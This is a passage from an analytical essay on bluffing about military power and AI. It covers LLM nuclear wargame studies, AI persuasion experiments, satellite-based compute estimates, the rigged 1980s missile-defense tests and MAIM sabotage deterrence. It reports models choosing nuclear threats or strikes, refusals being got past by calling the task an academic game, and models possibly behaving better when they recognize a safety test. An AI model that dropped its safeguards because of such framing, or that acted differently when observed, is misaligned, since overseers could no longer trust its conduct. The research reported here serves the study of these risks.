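A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), also found less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time but nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time. Some of those threats might have been bluffs, but each question was separate, so no opponent could defy a threat and no second move could show whether the model would carry it out.

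The researchers also asked each escalation question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The researchers note that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

The language a model reasons in can affect its decisions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear strike on an opponent that could not retaliate. In a scenario where the attacker was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English, but in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt. Five other models launched in most runs in every language tested.

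Touchent described the task to the models as an academic game because several had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model told that it is playing a game may lie or launch a strike more readily than it would in a real crisis. It could also behave better than usual if it recognizes a safety test, so it is hard to predict whether the game overstates or understates these tendencies.

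In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play 3,604 games based on a real dispute, the American attempt to acquire Greenland. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 percent of the games the researchers counted as clean. Prompts that stressed Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its usual level.

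### Making a false army believable

These experiments mostly test choosing when to bluff, which is a different skill from making an invented force convincing. Poker players hide their cards, but everyone knows what is in the deck and nobody can add to it. In Payne's game, the program showed each side the other's military strength every turn and kept an accurate record of its recent actions. The models therefore could not invent divisions, and they did not have to work out from satellite pictures or spies' reports whether a division was real.

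A better test would give one side a limited budget for decoys, false radio traffic and double agents, and let the other side pay for inspections that sometimes fail. It would also need an independent record of which forces exist. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in open-ended wargames a language model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens next. Such a model could treat an imaginary army as real just because a player described it well.

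Language models can already persuade people with words, which is one part of deception. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured agreement with statements about British politics on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41 percent) more than a fixed message written by AI, which implies that the conversation moved them about 10 points in total. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52 percent). A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

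A bluffer needs people to act or hold back, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who discussed a real petition with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had a neutral conversation. The petitions covered subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. Effects on opinion did not predict effects on signing, so a message that convinces people an army is strong may not make them give way to it.

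Both experiments tested members of the public, not officials or military experts. So did *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which recruited people through a paid survey site to discuss immigration and the minimum wage. Signing a petition also takes seconds and carries almost no risk, whereas an officer who abandons his government may be risking his life. Intelligence analysts can check a claim against secret reports and ask colleagues to challenge it, which should make them harder to persuade. But the German staff in June 1944 were experts and still accepted Garbo's warning about Calais, partly because they already agreed with it.

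## Claiming to possess powerful AI

A government could also bluff about AI. It might claim to have a system that could shut down a rival's power grid or find its submarines, and demand a concession. Khrushchev's missile claims worked in much the same way, but missiles need launch sites, which a rival can look for. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that fits on a few storage drives, and nobody can tell from outside how capable it is.

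Public models are an imperfect guide to a company's most capable AI, because companies test new models privately before releasing them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, so most outsiders could not try it for seven months. A strong public model, like Sputnik, proves its maker's skill, but rivals still have to guess what else the maker has.

Test scores can mislead too. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the released model later placed around 32nd. Similarly, the Do 17 bomber shown at Zurich had special engines. Even an honest score may not predict military value, because a model that does well on exam problems would have to cope in war with broken communications and an enemy trying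 to mislead it.

### Counting chips from orbit

Powerful AI needs large numbers of specialized chips, which are harder to hide than weights. The chips give off heat, and the cooling equipment often stands on roofs where satellites can photograph it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used such pictures to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They published the work with Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of the world's largest AI data centers. The estimate took four steps:

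1. They looked for buildings with dense cooling equipment. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers and probably hold no powerful AI chips. That left four buildings.
2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
3. They looked for signs of use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists colored blurs on the cooling fans, which mean that the fans were turning, as well as water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026.
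4. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into the number of Nvidia H100s, a common American chip, that would do the same work. By this measure, Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, or about 12 percent at the top of the range.

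A bluffer could inflate an estimate like this somewhat. The pictures show how much heat a building could get rid of, and the analysts have to infer what is inside. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of the rack space is in use because that is the reported rate for the area. A government could put up extra cooling towers, run the fans and leave the racks empty, saving the cost of the chips. Thermal images might reveal that the buildings were cold, so the government might also have to run electric heaters inside them.

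A country's chip supply limits how much AI computing power it can credibly claim, since it cannot install more chips than it makes, buys or smuggles. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Production figures can also make a claim more believable. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with one trillion parameters (numerical weights) on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. Huawei alone had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so the number of chips is plausible. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether that many chips worked together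 well enough to train the model.

### What computing capacity leaves out

Power supply is easier to observe than chips but less informative. In July 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2's power draw at 1,246 megawatts. Horinger's three running buildings draw about 170 megawatts, or 14 percent as much, but the November comparison gives Horinger only half that share of the computing capacity because its chips are less efficient. The July list puts Colossus 2's capacity higher, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce Horinger's share to between 5 and 6 percent. An analyst who judged by power alone would overrate Horinger by a factor of two or more.

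Estimates for a whole country are even less certain. The newsletter ChinaTalk published two for China on consecutive days, both titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The first put the total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, based on chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling reports and rented foreign capacity. The second put it at about 2.8 million, based on an estimate of how much computing China's AI companies need. The second author knew the first figure and admitted to a lot of guessing, so their close agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

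If these totals are about right, Horinger has only 3 percent of China's capacity. Some of the rest is outside the country, so photographs of Chinese sites would not show it. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews that cites the *South China Morning Post*, puts the computing power China rents remotely from foreign data centers in 2026 at about 1 million H100-equivalents.

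Outsiders also can't tell from a data center's capacity what its chips are doing. The same data center could answer customers' questions one week and search for flaws in a rival's software the next. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to check who their customers are.

Computing capacity is also an unreliable guide to the quality of a country's models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, but puts their AI models at parity with China's. A state could also steal a good model's weights and run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Chip counts are therefore better for refuting certain large claims than for confirming that a model is good. A country with 80,000 H100-equivalents could not run as many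 copies of a large model as one with a million, but each copy might be just as capable.

### The cost of proving it

A government with a real AI weapon might ruin it by proving that it exists. If the government showed a rival the flaw that let it into an air-defense network, the rival would fix the flaw, but if it said nothing, the rival would have no reason to concede anything. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes this as a trade-off between political advantage and effectiveness in war. Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device to deter nuclear attack but is attacked before announcing it.

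According to *Conceal or Reveal?*, most earlier scholarship held that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that a rival could counter it.

An AI system that finds software flaws might partly meet the first condition. Suppose it has found 100 serious flaws in a rival's networks. Its owner could reveal five, which the rival would fix, and keep the other 95. But the rival would also search its own software harder, perhaps with its own AI, and might find many of the others. The rival also couldn't be sure that any others existed, since a bluffer could have bought the five from criminals.

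*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar et al., 2023) showed how to use cryptography to prove that a program contains a flaw without revealing what the flaw is. But the rival would still learn which program to search, and the proof would not show that an AI system had found the flaw.

Some capabilities are safer to reveal because they take years to counter. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, contrasts them with code-breaking and electronic warfare, which states guard closely because a rival can counter them quickly. His main example is stealth, the design of aircraft that radar can hardly detect. The US defense secretary announced the technology in August 1980, partly to deflect criticism of the decision to cancel the B-1 bomber. The Pentagon kept its first stealth fighter, the F-117, secret until November 1988, five years after it became operational. In 1985 American intelligence expected Soviet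 air defenses to remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade, so Moscow could do little in response except spend money on air defense. AI hacking tools probably resemble code-breaking more than stealth.

Mahnken suggests that the United States hint at capabilities that may not exist. He thinks this could strengthen deterrence, and that poorly understood areas of science could be especially suitable for such hints. AI fits that description, though he does not single it out for this purpose. He also warns that China's and Russia's claims about new weapons may be exaggerated or false, and that the United States could waste money trying to counter those weapons.

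### The missile-defense tests of 1983 and 1984

The US Army once prepared to fake a technological success of this kind. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, it tried to hit and destroy a mock nuclear warhead with an interceptor more than 100 nautical miles above the Earth. The warhead flew from California toward Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the interceptor launched from the atoll. The interceptor would unfold a net of metal spokes 13 feet across before impact.

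In tests of a missile defense interceptor, the Defense Department had explosives put on the target so that a near miss would look like a hit. It hoped to change what Soviet leaders believed about American missile defense, and so influence their position in arms control talks and their spending on countermeasures, according to Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994). The plan was in place for the first two tests, but both interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work. The department dropped the plan before the third test, which also failed. The fourth interceptor hit its target on 10 June 1984.

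Mahnken lists several reasons for dropping the plan. After two misses, officials would have struggled to present the system as reliable. If the Soviets had discovered the bluff, they might have doubted other American technology as well. Managers also found the deception hard to run and wanted its staff for other work.

In August 1993 former officials told the *New York Times* that the fourth test had also been rigged so that Congress would keep paying for missile defense. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* reported the charge and added that Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary at the time of the test, would neither confirm nor deny approving the deception program. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article in the Army magazine The Eagle, describes one version of the accusation, in which a radar beacon on the target had guided the interceptor.

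The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, rejected the main accusation in July 1994. Its report, *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), concluded that the interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor and that the collision had destroyed the target without help from explosives. The beacon helped ground crews track the target, and the interceptor had no receiver for it. But the department had made the target easier for the sensor to see. GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work. Nobody had told Congress about this change or the deception plan.

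The hit was real, but Congress did not know how much help the sensor had received. Senator David Pryor, who had asked for the inquiry, remained convinced that the easier target was part of a pattern of deception, a broader charge than the GAO's evidence supports. A demonstration of military AI could similarly mislead people if its makers chose easy conditions without disclosing them.

Soviet leaders did take American missile defense seriously. Mahnken quotes their ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, saying that they treated President Reagan's announcement of the program as a real threat. The deception plan cannot explain this, since the Army never faked a hit. Soviet respect for American technology is a better explanation. Other countries might also assume that a country with excellent public AI models has secret ones, even if it fakes nothing, but they could become less willing to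 assume this if they caught it faking.

### Concession, racing or attack

A rival that believes the claim may still sabotage the AI project rather than give way. Suppose the rival would lose 40 by conceding. If it tried sabotage, it would lose 20 through retaliation and diplomatic damage, plus another 60 if the sabotage failed. If the probability of failure is f, the expected loss from sabotage is 20 + 60f, so sabotage is the better choice whenever f is below one third.

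Sabotage will probably fail if the AI system is finished and its owner has stored copies in many places, so the rival would do better to concede. If the system is still being trained at one large data center, sabotage may look like the better option. A bluffer should therefore claim to have a finished weapon, but the rival may then demand a demonstration. A promise of a breakthrough next year is harder to test, but it gives the rival a reason to attack before then.

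Fearon's 1995 article on war gives another reason for such an attack. A state that expects to become much stronger cannot reliably promise not to use its strength later, so a rival may prefer to fight before then. A bluffer that exaggerates its progress gives rivals this reason to attack without gaining the strength to defend itself. The belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction helped bring on the 2003 invasion in a similar way.

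The rival can also build its own AI, as the United States built missiles in response to Khrushchev's claims. Sometimes the bluffer would welcome the rival's spending. Mahnken describes how the Soviet Union spent heavily on developing the MiG-25 fighter and the SA-5 missile to counter fast, high-altitude American aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed. He doubts that such a plan would work as well against China, which has a much stronger economy than the Soviet Union had. AI is also a poor subject for this kind of trick, because the rival may succeed in building the powerful system that the bluffer only claimed to have.

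### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that fear of sabotage could keep the peace. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. If one state seemed close to building it, rivals would fear that the state would dominate them or lose control of the system. They could spy on the project, then hack it and, if necessary, bomb its data centers. Because each state knows this, none should try to gain a monopoly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

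The three men say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist between the major powers, not calling for attacks, much as earlier writers analyzed nuclear deterrence without wanting nuclear war. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts this deterrence with proposals for one state to seize a monopoly through superintelligence, or for a private group to use advanced AI to destroy everyone else's AI chips.

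Some critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI progress for MAIM to work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, and that a breakthrough could come too quickly for rivals to notice. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear retaliation would follow a visible attack, whereas sabotage must come before the danger is certain. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

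It is also hard for a government to prove that it can sabotage a rival's data center. If it revealed how it had got in, it would lose its access, so it may have to ask the rival to take its word, as a bluffer would. A threat to strike the data center with missiles is more credible in this respect, since everyone can see that the missiles exist, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a war.

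MAIM would probably encourage states to hide their progress more than to exaggerate it. A state that claimed to have powerful AI it lacked could lose its data centers to sabotage. A state that was ahead would have reason to hide its lead, like the strong states that feign weakness in Slantchev's model.

### Verifying AI development between states

Most proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements start with chips, because inspectors can count them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors could rerun parts of it to check the records against the snapshots. Inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could train a forbidden model on undeclared ones.

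*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify such agreements. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check one another with considerable confidence, but when they wrote, many of the necessary technologies did not exist or had not been seriously tested.

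Such checks would make some AI bluffs much harder. A bluffer with only an empty building and running fans could not produce snapshots of a model in training. But inspectors who confirmed that 100,000 chips had trained a large model would still have to find out what the model could do. They could bring new problems in a sealed envelope and watch the system solve them, which would be good evidence of, for example, mathematical skill. Testing whether it could break into real military networks, however, would raise the same reveal-or-conceal problem as before.

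Inspections could also make sabotage easier, since an accurate list of data centers would show an attacker where to strike. States that fear attack may therefore refuse inspections that would reassure their rivals. Even a state that agreed to give up a dangerous model would have trouble proving that it had done so. It could delete the weights in front of inspectors, but they could not be sure it had not kept a copy elsewhere.
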